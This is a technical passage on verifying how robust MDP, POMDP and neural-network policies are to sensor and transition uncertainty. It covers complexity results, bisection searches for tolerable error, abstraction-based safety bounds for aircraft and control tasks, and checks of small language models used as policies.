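Interval models let each row of transition probabilities vary independently, but one cause often affects many rows. For example, if a floor is more slippery than expected in one place, it is probably more slippery everywhere. Treating the errors as independent still gives a valid bound, but that bound may cover combinations of errors that cannot occur.

*Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) studies both kinds of error. In its example, two companies discharge wastewater into a river, and each can treat its water first. If only one does, the river's quality improves from normal to high with probability 0.5 + x, and high quality lasts for another step with probability 0.75 − x. Both probabilities depend on the same unknown x, which lies between 0 and 0.25.

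Starting from normal, the quality is high after each of the next two steps with probability (0.5 + x)(0.75 − x). This is never below 0.375, its value at x = 0, so the uncertainty cannot lower it. If each probability had its own interval from 0.5 to 0.75, both could be 0.5 at once, and the product could fall to 0.25. The interval model would therefore give α = 0.125, when the correct value is 0.

Shared errors are harder to analyse. For the probability of reaching a target in an MDP, Berthon and colleagues give these upper limits on the difficulty of checking a threshold against all permitted errors:

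| Kind of error | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Each probability varies independently by up to ε | polynomial time |
| A fixed number of shared unknowns | in both NP and co-NP |
| Any number of shared unknowns | as hard, at most, as checking a formula for all real values of its variables |

The problem becomes harder when groups of agents choose strategies with limited memory and incomplete observations. It is then in Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP, for the first two kinds of error. If the strategies can use unlimited memory, no algorithm can solve the problem in general.

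For expected costs with a fixed discount factor, recent results are stronger. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, prove that policy iteration finds the exact worst case when each transition probability can vary independently by a limited amount. The number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in the size of the model and does not depend on how many digits the probabilities have. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets* (2026) proves the same for limits on the total variation distance. Neither result directly covers the probability of an eventual collision, which has no discount, but the polynomial-time result for independent errors does, even for an attack MDP in which both the readings and the transition probabilities can be wrong.

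## Finding the largest sensor error a policy can tolerate

The bounds so far start from a known error size and give the resulting change in probability. An engineer choosing a sensor, or deciding when to replace a worn one, often knows the acceptable change and needs to find the largest error that stays within it.

For errors in whole units, the attack MDP is enough to find the largest tolerable ε. In the corridor, the worst-case crash probability exceeds the nominal one by 0.1843 at ε = 1 and by 0.4117 at ε = 2. The largest tolerable ε is therefore 1 for α = 0.2 and 0 for α = 0.18.

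When a feature has a wider range, bisection avoids testing every ε. It works because the smallest valid α never falls as ε rises. The search keeps one ε that is tolerable and a larger one that is not, tests a value halfway between them, and replaces one of the two with it. In the corridor with α = 0.2, the search starts with 0 and 2, finds that 1 is tolerable, and stops because no whole number lies between 1 and 2. For a fuel gauge with levels from 0 to 10, four more tests are enough after ε = 10 has failed. If the program stored all the network's outputs for ε = 10, it can run these tests without querying the network again.

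In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) ask the same question about sensors that err at random. They look for the largest change in the readings' probabilities that keeps the policy's performance above a required level.

### Policies for a noisy sensor

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP with such a sensor. When action a leads to state s′, the policy receives an observation o instead of s′, with probability Z(o | a, s′). A fuel gauge might show the true level with probability 0.9, and one unit too much or too little with probability 0.05 each.

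Since a single reading can be wrong, a good policy may need to combine several, which requires memory. A finite-state controller is a policy with limited memory, made up of nodes and a rule that gives the next node for each observation. Each node n has one action α(n). For example, a controller for inspecting parts could accept a part only after two passing measurements, using one node to remember the first. A memoryless network is also a finite-state controller, with one node per action, because the latest observation alone determines the next node.

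Volk and colleagues note that verifying a POMDP over all policies that can use the whole history is undecidable, so no algorithm can do it in every case. Evaluating one given controller is much easier, because the pairs of a state s and a node n form a Markov chain. The value of a pair is the expected total reward from there:

V(s, n) = R(s, α(n)) + γ Σ Tr(s, α(n), s′) · Z(o | α(n), s′) · V(s′, n′), summed over s′ and o

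Here n′ is the node that observation o leads to from n. Without a discount, this value can again be the probability of reaching a target. Kraske and colleagues allow γ = 1 only for a limited number of steps, so their results cover, for example, a collision within 100 steps, but not a collision at any point in the future.

### Changing how often a reading appears

A changed sensor has new probabilities Z′, and the deviation is at most δ if

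|Z′(o | a, s′) − Z(o | a, s′)| ≤ δ for all o, a and s′

In this section δ is a number, not an attack map. With δ = 0.03, the fuel gauge could show the true level with probability 0.87 and one unit too much with probability 0.08. The task is to find the largest δ for which no permitted Z′ lowers the value by more than Δ, the largest acceptable loss.

This adversary is weaker than one who picks the observation. Suppose the corridor's sensor shows position 2 as position 3 with probability 0.01 and is otherwise correct. Each 0.01 increase in that probability raises the crash probability by 0.001843. If the crash probability may rise by 0.05, δ can be as large as 0.271, so the robot can misread position 2 on 28% of runs. An adversary who picks the observation can cause the misreading every time, which raises the crash probability to 0.2238.

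At δ = 1, the two models are equivalent if the deviation can also depend on the history, because the adversary can give any possible observation a probability of 1, which is the same as picking it.

"Possible" here means possible under the original sensor model. Kraske and colleagues don't let a deviation introduce new observations, partly because a controller may have no rule for them. If the model's sensor is perfect, each state has only one possible observation, and its probability has to stay at 1. The method then returns δ = 1, which doesn't measure how the policy would perform after a real misreading. An engineer therefore has to include every plausible misreading in the original model, even if its probability is tiny.

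Earlier work mostly took the uncertainty as given and looked for a policy. For example, *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) starts from intervals on the transition and observation probabilities and computes a controller that has to work for all values in those intervals. The reverse problem, finding the largest sensor error a given policy can tolerate, suits an engineer who has a policy but no reliable intervals.

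### Fixed and changing deviations

Kraske and colleagues define two variants of the problem. In the *sticky* variant, the adversary fixes one set of probabilities Z′(o | a, s′) for the whole run. In the *non-sticky* variant, the probabilities can also depend on the history of actions and observations.

The terms come from *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* by Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), who illustrate them with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, while the effect of wind changes over time. Assuming a fixed probability gives the same worst case as assuming a changing one for many models in which the policy has access to the true state, but Bovy and colleagues prove that the two worst cases can differ when the policy has only observations.

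A small example by Kraske and colleagues shows why. A rover must either drive through sand or go around it. It can cross sand that is large-grained and smooth or small-grained and angular, but gets stuck in the other two kinds. All four kinds are equally likely. The rover measures the grain size and then the texture, and each measurement is wrong with probability 0.01. Crossing successfully earns 1, going around earns 0.9, and getting stuck earns 0.

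Two wrong measurements cancel out, so the rover makes the wrong choice only if exactly one is wrong. The wrong choice lowers the value by 0.1 if the sand is passable and by 0.9 if it isn't, or by 0.5 on average. A rover that always chose correctly would earn 0.95, so the nominal value is 0.95 − 0.5 · (2 · 0.01 · 0.99) = 0.9401.

With δ = 0.1, the adversary can raise each error probability to 0.11. But if the size measurement was wrong, a second error would save the rover, so a non-sticky adversary then keeps the texture error probability at 0.01. A sticky adversary has to use the same texture error probability whether or not the size measurement was wrong.

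| | Sticky | Non-sticky |
|---|---|---|
| Texture error after a correct size measurement | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Texture error after a wrong size measurement | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Probability of the wrong choice | 0.1958 | 0.2068 |
| Worst value at δ = 0.1 | 0.8521 | 0.8466 |
| Largest δ for a 10% loss of value | 0.1078 | 0.1006 |

The non-sticky adversary can also choose any fixed deviation, so the non-sticky δ is never larger than the sticky one. An engineer who expects a constant calibration error can safely use the non-sticky δ, although it may understate the error the policy can tolerate.

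### Robust Interval Search

As with ε, a larger δ only adds options for the adversary, so the worst value never rises. The algorithm, Robust Interval Search, therefore bisects on δ just as the corridor search does on ε:

1. Compute the nominal value.
2. Compute the worst value at δ = 1. If the loss is at most Δ, return 1.
3. Otherwise, start with the interval from 0 to 1 and compute the worst value at its midpoint.
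4. If the loss there is at most Δ, make the midpoint the new lower end. If not, make it the new upper end.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the interval is short enough, and return the lower end.

Robust Interval Search continues upwards when the loss equals Δ, because the loss may stay at Δ over a range of deviations and the aim is to find the largest. An ordinary root-finding method would stop as soon as the loss equalled Δ. Shrinking the interval to 10⁻⁷ takes 24 rounds, however large the POMDP is, and nearly all the work is in computing the worst values.

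### Why the non-sticky variant is easier

A deviation that depends on the controller's current node can do as much harm as one that depends on the entire history, so there is no need to consider a separate deviation for each history, whose number grows exponentially with the number of steps. The controller's only memory is its current node. If two histories end in the same state and node, the controller will act identically from then on, and the adversary will have the same options. By induction over the remaining steps, the worst value is the same after both histories. With a time limit, the deviation may also have to depend on the number of steps left.

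This turns the problem into one about interval Markov chains. Putting the intervals on the combined probability of a move and an observation would give the adversary too much power. Suppose a robot goes left or right with probability 0.5 each, and the sensor then shows "clear" with probability 0.9. The four combined probabilities are 0.45, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.05. For δ = 0.1, each can vary by 0.05, so the adversary could choose 0.4, 0, 0.5 and 0.1. The robot would then go left with probability 0.4, although a sensor error cannot affect where it goes.

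Kraske and colleagues avoid this with a *two-step interval Markov chain*. In the first step, the environment moves to s′ with its usual probabilities while the node stays the same. In the second, the observation changes the node while the state stays the same, and only this step's probabilities are intervals. The chain has two states for each state-node pair, plus a starting state. Each original step becomes two, so the discount factor per step becomes √γ.

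The intervals can be too narrow when several observations lead to the same node. Kraske and colleagues widen the total probability of moving to a node by δ, although their definition allows each observation's probability to deviate by δ. For example, suppose four observations have probability 0.25 each, and two lead to node A and two to node B. With δ = 0.1, the adversary can raise the probability of each observation leading to A to 0.35, which gives A a total probability of 0.7, but the chain allows only 0.6. The calculated δ could then be too large. This matters for a memoryless network with many readings and few actions, if the controller has one node per action. Giving each observation its own copy of the node solves the problem. The rover example is unaffected because each measurement has only two possible results.

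For a given δ, linear programming finds the worst value of the two-step chain in polynomial time, and bisection repeats this only a small number of times. The non-sticky variant therefore takes time polynomial in the size of the chain. If there is a step limit and no discount, the time is also polynomial in the number of steps.

In the sticky variant, one unknown probability can appear in many rows of the chain, once for each node with the same action. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory*, shows how such connections between rows can make even evaluating a fixed policy NP-hard. His proof uses a graph in which a run earns 1 at each visit to its starting point. The adversary chooses the transition probabilities along the edges, but the probabilities into each point must add up to 1, and so must those out of it.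 The adversary minimizes the reward by sending the run through every other point before it returns, when the graph allows this. Computing the worst value therefore determines whether such a tour exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

Kraske and colleagues conclude from known results on chains with shared unknowns that their sticky algorithm cannot run in polynomial time unless P = NP. Its running time is at most exponential in the number of unknowns. Their program uses parameter lifting, which first treats every occurrence of an unknown as independent and so gives a conservative bound. It then splits the range of the unknowns into smaller regions, where this assumption makes less difference.

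### Run times and tolerable deviations

Kraske and colleagues tested both variants on standard problems. In RockSample, a rover uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks to collect. In Tiger, an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one. For an accepted loss of 10%, the searches took these times:

| Problem | POMDP states | Controller nodes | States in two-step chain | Time, non-sticky | Relevant unknowns, sticky | Time, sticky |
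|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample 3 × 3 | 73 | 13 | 1,899 | 1.4 s | 2 | 1.5 s |
| RockSample 5 × 5 | 801 | 21 | 33,643 | 1.7 s | 2 | 121 s |
| RockSample 7 × 7 | 6,273 | 30 | 376,381 | 351 s | 2 | 12,487 s |
| RockSample 8 × 8 | 16,385 | 47 | 1,540,191 | 1,844 s | not reported | not reported |
| Tiger, horizon 3 | 8 | 9 | 145 | 0.002 s | 4 | 1.2 s |
| Tiger, horizon 5 | 12 | 16 | 385 | 0.006 s | 8 | 277 s |
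| Tiger, horizon 6 | 14 | 26 | 729 | 0.013 s | 10 | out of memory |

The sticky times cover only the work done in Storm, so the full searches took longer. The sticky runs also had a limit of 35 steps, while the non-sticky RockSample runs had none. Even so, in the Tiger rows, ten shared unknowns were enough to exhaust the memory on a POMDP with only 14 states.

The tolerable deviation varies widely between problems. For the non-sticky variant without a step limit, it was as follows (Baby is about deciding when to feed a crying baby):

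| Accepted loss of value | Tiger | RockSample 5 × 5 | Baby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0031 | 0.1413 | 0.0268 |
| 25% | 0.0149 | 0.7063 | 0.1405 |
| 45% | 0.0260 | 1 | 0.2622 |
| 85% | 0.0469 | 1 | 0.4980 |

In Tiger, changing the observation probabilities by less than 0.05 can reduce the value by 85%. In RockSample, even the worst permitted sensor reduces it by only 35%, so the policy tolerates any deviation if the accepted loss is above 35%. These percentages depend on how the designer sets the rewards, since adding a constant reward to every step changes the percentage lost but not the policy's behaviour. Expressing the accepted loss as a change in the probability of an event avoids this dependence.

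As a check, Kraske and colleagues drew at least 100,000 random sensor models per setting from the extremes of the permitted range. None caused a greater loss than the computed worst case. Fixed deviations caused the same loss as history-dependent ones, so on these problems the non-sticky result did not noticeably overstate the loss from fixed deviations.

In a larger version of the rover problem, the rover has to navigate a grid. If a 20% loss is acceptable, the tolerable deviation is 0.2, so the accuracy of each measurement can fall from 99% to 79%. In 10,000 simulated runs with the worst sensor, the rover more often took the long way around passable sand, but still reached its target. The serious losses came from impassable sand, where it got stuck more often.

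In a simplified model of cancer screening, the test misses 20% of early cancers and gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy patients. The policy achieves 98.53 quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length and quality of life. The tolerable deviation reaches 1 at an accepted loss of about 48 years, so even a test with the worst possible error rates could not reduce the total by more than that. This is partly because the policy waits at least four times before each test and gains a year for each wait, whatever the test later shows.

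The search can also distinguish between policies that look equally good. Two policies for inspecting parts both let through about one in 100 faulty parts. The first policy relies on a machine with 99% accuracy, while the second is designed for a machine with about 90%. The second can tolerate measurements that are much less accurate at almost every accepted error rate, up to the limit where both policies can tolerate any measurement error.

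### Approximate values

The proof that the returned δ is safe assumes exact values, but the programs compute approximations. Kraske and colleagues state that their result can miss the required value by at most the precision of this computation, which they set to 10⁻⁷. For the non-sticky variant, they used the package described in *IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024). With a step limit, the package performs exactly the required number of rounds, so only rounding errors remain. Without one, it uses the usual stopping rule for value iteration, which Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) call unsound in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

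With a discount, the true error is still easy to bound. Grand-Clément shows that in ordinary MDPs, if the last round changed the values by at most c, they are within c/(1 − γ) of the true values. The same argument works for the two-step chain with √γ in place of γ. For γ = 0.99 and c = 10⁻⁷, the error is at most 0.00002, about 200 times the set precision. An error this small is harmless in most applications, but the factor grows as γ approaches 1.

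Without a discount or a step limit, no such rule exists, so the program needs a method that computes lower and upper bounds. Meggendorfer and colleagues provide one that solved models with a million states in under a minute. Their fast version generally requires every permitted model to have the same possible transitions. Setting a small minimum probability for each possible observation, as Kraske and colleagues did in their sticky experiments, meets this condition.

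Given such bounds, each test in the bisection should subtract the lower bound on the worst value from the upper bound on the nominal value, and accept δ only if the difference is at most Δ. This guarantees that every accepted δ is tolerable, but imprecise bounds can make the search reject a tolerable δ and return one that is too small. Where the worst value hardly changes with δ, even a tiny numerical error can make the result much too small.

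## Bounds for systems too large to enumerate state by state

The calculations so far list every reachable state, and building the attack MDP also requires the policy's action for every permitted reading. Either list can be too long. Each additional moving object multiplies the number of states, and a real-valued feature, such as the angle of a pole, makes the number infinite. Even a model with few states can have too many readings, since a single state has more than 280 million if each of ten features can be off by up to three units.

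When a system has too many states to enumerate, a program can still compute an upper bound on Pmax by analysing many states or readings at once. The bound may be higher than the true worst case but is never lower.

### Keeping actions that cannot occur

A program may be unable to determine Ω(s), the set of actions that permitted readings can produce in state s, but still find a larger set that contains it. An attack MDP built from these larger sets gives the adversary every choice it has in the exact model, plus some that no reading can produce. Adding choices cannot lower the maximum or raise the minimum, so the computed Pmax is at least the true one and the computed Pmin is at most the true one. If a set omits even one possible action, the bounds can be false.

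In the corridor at ε = 1, the policy chooses "careful" at position 1 for both permitted readings. If the analysis cannot exclude "fast" there, it reports the worst case for ε = 2, which is 0.4512 instead of 0.2238. The impact then appears to be 0.4117 instead of 0.1843, so an engineer with a tolerance of 0.2 would reject a policy that meets it. Wrongly keeping an action changes Pmax only if the adversary would use that action.

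### Limits on the network's outputs

To avoid listing readings, a program can treat them as a continuous range and calculate limits on the network's outputs over the whole range. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, passes the lowest and highest possible values through the network layer by layer. Suppose the corridor's policy goes fast when the following score is positive, where r is the position reading:

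d(r) = 2 · relu(r − 1) − relu(r) − 0.6

The score is −1.6, −0.6 and 0.4 for readings 1, 2 and 3, so the policy goes fast only at 3. For readings from 1 to 2, relu(r − 1) lies between 0 and 1, and relu(r) between 1 and 2. Interval arithmetic combines the highest value of relu(r − 1) with the lowest value of relu(r), which gives an upper limit of 2 · 1 − 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Since this limit is positive, the program cannot exclude "fast" and reports 0.4512. But no reading produces this combination, because relu(r − 1) is 1 only at r = 2, where relu(r) is 2.

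Splitting the range at 1.5 solves the problem. The upper limit is −0.6 for readings from 1 to 1.5 and −0.1 for readings from 1.5 to 2. Both are negative, so the program excludes "fast" and reports the exact value, 0.2238. Branch-and-bound methods repeat such splits until every part has a clear answer or is too small to split further.

A program can also carry formulas through the network instead of numbers. When r is between 1 and 2, both neurons receive inputs of at least 0, so the score simplifies to r − 2.6 and is at most −0.6 without any splitting. If a neuron's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, no single linear formula gives relu(z) exactly. The program then uses linear bounds: relu(z) is at least 0, at least z, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l).

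Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network can produce a given output over a range of inputs is NP-hard. Marzari and colleagues note that branch-and-bound may need exponentially many steps in the worst case. They list Marabou among the tools that can answer every such question given enough time. α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with splitting.

A continuous range also contains readings that a whole-number feature cannot take. If a network output "careful" at 1 and 2 but "fast" at 1.5, splitting the range would never exclude "fast". It is easy to query the network directly for two readings, but for millions, this loss of precision may be worth accepting.

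### From states to regions

If there are too many states, a program can divide the state space into finitely many regions, which the model checker treats as single states. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this approach for trained policies with correct observations. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, allowed for sensor errors by widening regions, but in a model without probabilities. The following procedure is a derivation that combines the two ideas into a robustness bound:

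1. Divide the state space into regions.
2. Widen each region c by ε in every direction, so that it includes all permitted readings for all its states.
3. Calculate limits on the network's outputs over the widened region, and collect every action they cannot exclude in a set A(c).
4. For each of these actions and each random outcome, find all regions that the run might enter from the original region c.
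5. Solve for the highest probability, assuming the worst action and, for each outcome, the worst next region.

For the probability of a crash, the last step solves

X(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ pᵢ · max over c′ in N(c, a, i) of X(c′)

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and N(c, a, i) contains the regions that outcome i can lead to. Any region that overlaps with a crash state has the value 1. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) used this equation for aircraft, without the widening. The equation assumes that each outcome has the same probability throughout a region. If the probabilities vary, intervals can replace them.

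An induction like the one for the attack MDP shows that the result is an upper limit. Suppose that, with k − 1 steps left, the value of each region is at least the true crash probability from every state in it, whatever the adversary does. In a state s of region c, any permitted reading lies in the widened region, so the policy's action is in A(c). Each outcome leads to a state in one of the regions in N(c, a, i), and the crash probability from there is at most the highest value among those regions. The crash probability from s is the average over the outcomes, so it is at most the value of c with k steps left.

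As with certificates, a bound on α also needs a lower limit on the nominal probability. To compute it, the program skips the widening, replaces the maxima with minima, and gives the value 1 only to regions entirely inside the crash area. Large regions can make the computed crash probability too high, because the model doesn't record progress within a region. Suppose a robot advances 0.1 metres per step through a one-metre stretch, with a crash probability of 0.01 per step. It crosses the stretch in ten steps and crashes with probability 0.096. If the whole stretch is one region, the worst case can leave the robot in that region after every step. Without a deadline, the computed crash probability is then 1. With a deadline of 20 steps it is 0.182, which is still too high but informative.

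### Faulty controllers and random policies

Bacci and Parker's guarantees have such a deadline. In their 2020 model, the environment is deterministic, and the randomness comes from faults in the controller. In the experiments, each action had a 0.2 probability of being "sticky", meaning the controller carried it out twice. Each region was a box, with one interval per feature.

Bacci and Parker used branch-and-bound to split each box into parts in which the network always picks the same action. The model checker then takes the worst case over these parts. This is more precise than allowing every action throughout the box, because the method applies each action only to the states where the network picks it. They proved that the probability of failure within k steps from any state in a box is at most the Pmax computed for that box.

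The method was tested on two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, for seven steps. The pendulum has only two features, but its model had about 160,000 abstract states. To improve the bounds, the program split starting boxes whose failure bound was too high and rebuilt the model from the smaller boxes. After 50 refinements, the model had about 225,000 states and the program had found new starting areas with a failure bound of 0. The pendulum analysis took roughly 50 minutes.

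In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) extended the method to policies that choose actions probabilistically. For each region, they calculated the lowest and highest output for every action and converted these into limits on the action's probability, which produced an interval MDP. For example, if the output for "fast" lies between 0 and 1 and the output for "careful" lies between 1 and 2, the probability of going fast lies between 0.12 and 0.5.

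Calculating these limits over the widened region would also cover sensor errors. In the earlier stochastic policy example, an interval from 0.1 to 0.4 for the probability of going fast gives the exact worst case of 0.126.

The bounds depend heavily on how the program forms the regions. Bacci and Parker compared boxes with octagons, which can also limit sums and differences of features. To save time, the program could merge a new region into an earlier one that contained it. It also split regions until the limits on each action's probability were no further apart than a chosen spread. The table gives some of their results for a ball that must keep bouncing and a car that must not overtake the one in front:

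| Environment | Steps | Regions | Merging | Allowed spread | Abstract states | Upper bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 20 | boxes | yes | 0.1 | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Ball | 20 | boxes | no | 0.1 | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 min |
| Ball | 20 | octagons | yes | 0.1 | 6,273 | 0 | 33 min |
| Car | 7 | boxes | yes | 0.5 | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Car | 7 | boxes | no | 0.5 | 8,395 | 0.17 | 64 min |
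| Car | 7 | octagons | no | 0.33 | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 min |

All the upper bounds for an environment are valid, so the lowest is closest to the true failure probability. The ball never stops bouncing within 20 steps, although one analysis gave a bound of 0.63 on the probability of failure. For the car, the bound of 0.62 is at least 20 times too high. A high bound alone therefore doesn't show that a policy is unsafe.

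### Refining the regions that matter

Katz and colleagues tested refinement on neural networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. The event is a near collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In a simplified version, the other aircraft starts each encounter descending at 90 feet per second. The table gives the highest bound over all encounters that start 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation:

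| Refinement | Regions | Time | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the advice changes | 340,000 | 157 s | 1 |
| Also where next regions differ in risk by over 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1 |
| The same, by over 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| The same, by over 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Also where possible actions differ in risk by over 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

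Most of the excess came from uncertainty about the next region. Refining the regions further by action lowered the bound only from 0.0305 to 0.0268 and took four times as long. Even so, the final 12 million regions are about 5% of the 236 million that a uniform grid of the smallest regions would need.

For the full model, Katz and colleagues obtained a bound of 0.0605 after about ten days on nine processor cores. In the worst starting region, both aircraft are descending rapidly. In level flight the bound was 0.0473, close to estimates from simulated encounters. The model represents pilots conservatively, as responding late and moving against the advice 20% of the time.

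These calculations assume correct observations. With sensor errors, refinement has a limit, because as a region shrinks to a single state, the widened region shrinks only to that state's perturbation set. Smaller regions remove error introduced by the analysis, but the adversary can still choose any observation in that set.

### Adding sensor errors

Julian and Kochenderfer divided the states of their horizontal system, which advises turns to the left or right, into 74.1 million regions. With correct observations, analysing the networks took 227 hours of processor time, and they proved that no near collision was possible if both aircraft flew as assumed. They then widened each region by 5% of the distance to the other aircraft to allow for errors in the measured position.

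The network analysis took about 100 times longer, and Julian and Kochenderfer could no longer prove safety. Many regions now allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, so the system might keep reversing its advice until the aircraft came too close. The failed proof doesn't show that the real system is unsafe, because the analysis can include impossible runs. A probabilistic analysis might not help much either, since the reversals are the adversary's choice, not random events. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising reversals during training or limiting them during flight.

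The slowdown, at least, seems avoidable. An action can occur in a widened region only if it can occur in one of the original regions that the widened region overlaps. A program could therefore analyse the network once, without sensor errors, and for each widened region combine the actions of all the original regions it overlaps. This analysis would work for every ε, but it would also have to cover readings outside the normal range. The result would be slightly less precise, because an action might occur only in the part of an original region that lies outside the widened one.

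Other methods also handle large state spaces and imperfect observations, but bound different quantities. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) guarantees a minimum reward, rather than bounding the probability of an event, when an adversary shifts observations by up to ε. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds an interval MDP for a policy that estimates its state from camera images with random rather than adversarial noise. Because the intervals are estimated from samples, the guarantee holds only with a chosen statistical confidence.

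In *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023) train a second neural network, h, as a certificate instead of building a finite model. For an upper bound on reward, h(s) must be at least the reward for the next step plus the average of h over the next states. This resembles the certificates for crash probabilities, but the average is over random sensor noise. An adversarial version would need the inequality to hold for every permitted sensor reading. Zhi and colleagues check the condition by dividing the state space into a grid, which they make finer if the check fails.

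### Regions defined by conditions

Boxes suit smooth physical systems. For systems with whole-number features and logical rules, *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) groups all states that satisfy the same conditions, such as x + y ≤ 1, into one abstract state. The method gives lower and upper bounds on the highest probability of failure over an unlimited number of steps.

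The program first groups the states into two regions by a single condition, whether a state is unsafe, and computes Pmax for the resulting abstract model. If Pmax is below the required threshold, the policy is safe. Otherwise the program collects the most likely paths to failure in the abstract model and checks whether they can occur. A path may be impossible because the environment doesn't allow it, or because the policy would pick a different action in the states the run actually reaches.

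Paths that are possible individually may also require different starting states. If two paths have probability 0.3 each but share no starting state, they establish a failure probability of 0.3, not 0.6. In all these cases, the program adds conditions that separate the states it had wrongly grouped together and tries again. This process eventually ends because the number of states is finite, but it may take too long in practice.

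Vinzent and colleagues tested 32 combinations of task and policy, with a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. In the blocks tasks, blocks can fall onto the table, and the policy fails if too many lie there. In the transport task, a truck with more than one package may drop its load. The networks have two hidden layers:

| Task | Neurons per hidden layer | Limits on failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
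| 4 blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 s |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 s |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 s |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 31,376 s |
| Transport | 16 | 0.10 to 1 | limit exceeded |

The program finished 16 of the 32 cases, with upper and lower bounds on the probability of failure at most 0.05 apart. In ten of these, the policy failed with probability 0.95 or more, so the upper bound was 1 and only the lower bound was informative. Policies that choose only among the available actions were especially hard to analyse, and nine of the 13 such cases exceeded the time or memory limit.

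This method could also cover sensor errors. The solver currently checks whether an abstract state contains a state s in which the policy picks a given action. For a robustness bound, it would look for a state s and a reading within ε of s that makes the policy pick the action. The extra condition is linear, so the same kind of solver could handle it. If the program also used this condition to check paths, both limits would apply to the worst-case probability.

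### Networks inside and outside the model

Vinzent and colleagues also tried five general model checkers, including Storm and PRISM. They encoded the network in the model, with a variable for each neuron and extra internal steps to calculate the outputs. The model checkers exceeded the time or memory limit in every case except one, a six-block task with 16 neurons per layer, which Storm solved in 180 seconds.

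COOL-MC, by contrast, queries the network while building the model, so the model that Storm solves contains no neurons. A larger network makes each query slower but doesn't make the model larger.

The failure of the encoded networks is therefore weak evidence about COOL-MC's method, which Vinzent and colleagues did not test. They report that enumerating the full state spaces of their tasks is infeasible. A policy may reach only a small part of such a space, as in the taxi example, but this is less likely here because the tasks have many possible starting states.

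### Language models as policies

When the policy is a language model, querying it can account for most of the computation. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) extended COOL-MC to such policies. For each reachable state, their program writes a prompt that describes the task and the state's features, and extracts an action from the model's answer. Storm then checks the resulting Markov chain as usual.

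The table compares some of these policies with trained networks. Failure means falling into the water in Frozen Lake and going bankrupt in the stock market:

| Environment | Policy | Reachable states | Failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 17 | 0.98 | 15,276 s |
| Frozen Lake | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 17 | 0.97 | 13 s |
| Frozen Lake | Mistral, 7 billion | 4 | 0 | 0.5 s |
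| Frozen Lake | trained network | 14 | 0.18 | under 1 s |
| Stock market | DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | unknown | unknown | over 5 hours |
| Stock market | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 691 | 0.15 | 678 s |
| Stock market | trained network | 130 | 0 | under 1 s |

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before answering and needed about 15 minutes per state, whereas COOL-MC needed about 3 milliseconds per state to build the million-state collision-avoidance chain with an ordinary neural network. Checking a single property is not enough, because Mistral's policy never falls into the water but reaches only four positions, too few to get from the start to the goal. The language models tested were small and ran on a single local computer, so their failure probabilities are weak evidence of what current language models can do.

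Gross and colleagues did not test false readings. In Frozen Lake, a robustness bound would need few or no new queries, because DeepSeek-R1's policy already reaches all 16 positions, which include any false position. In the stock market, one-unit errors in all five features give up to 243 readings per state. Llama reaches 691 states, so a bound would need up to 167,913 prompts, which would take almost two days at Llama's measured speed. Storing answers to repeated prompts would reduce this.

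Output bounds are harder to use for language models than for small networks. Marzari and colleagues list a version of α,β-CROWN for transformers, the type of network behind language models, but don't consider it ready for reinforcement learning. A language model also generates its answer one token at a time, using each token as input for the next, so bounds on one output don't determine the final action.

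A numerical ε covers only changes to the numbers in the prompt. To cover changes in wording, an engineer could list alternative prompts for each state and use them as the perturbation set. The attack MDP would then give the exact worst case over the listed prompts, but not over other wordings.

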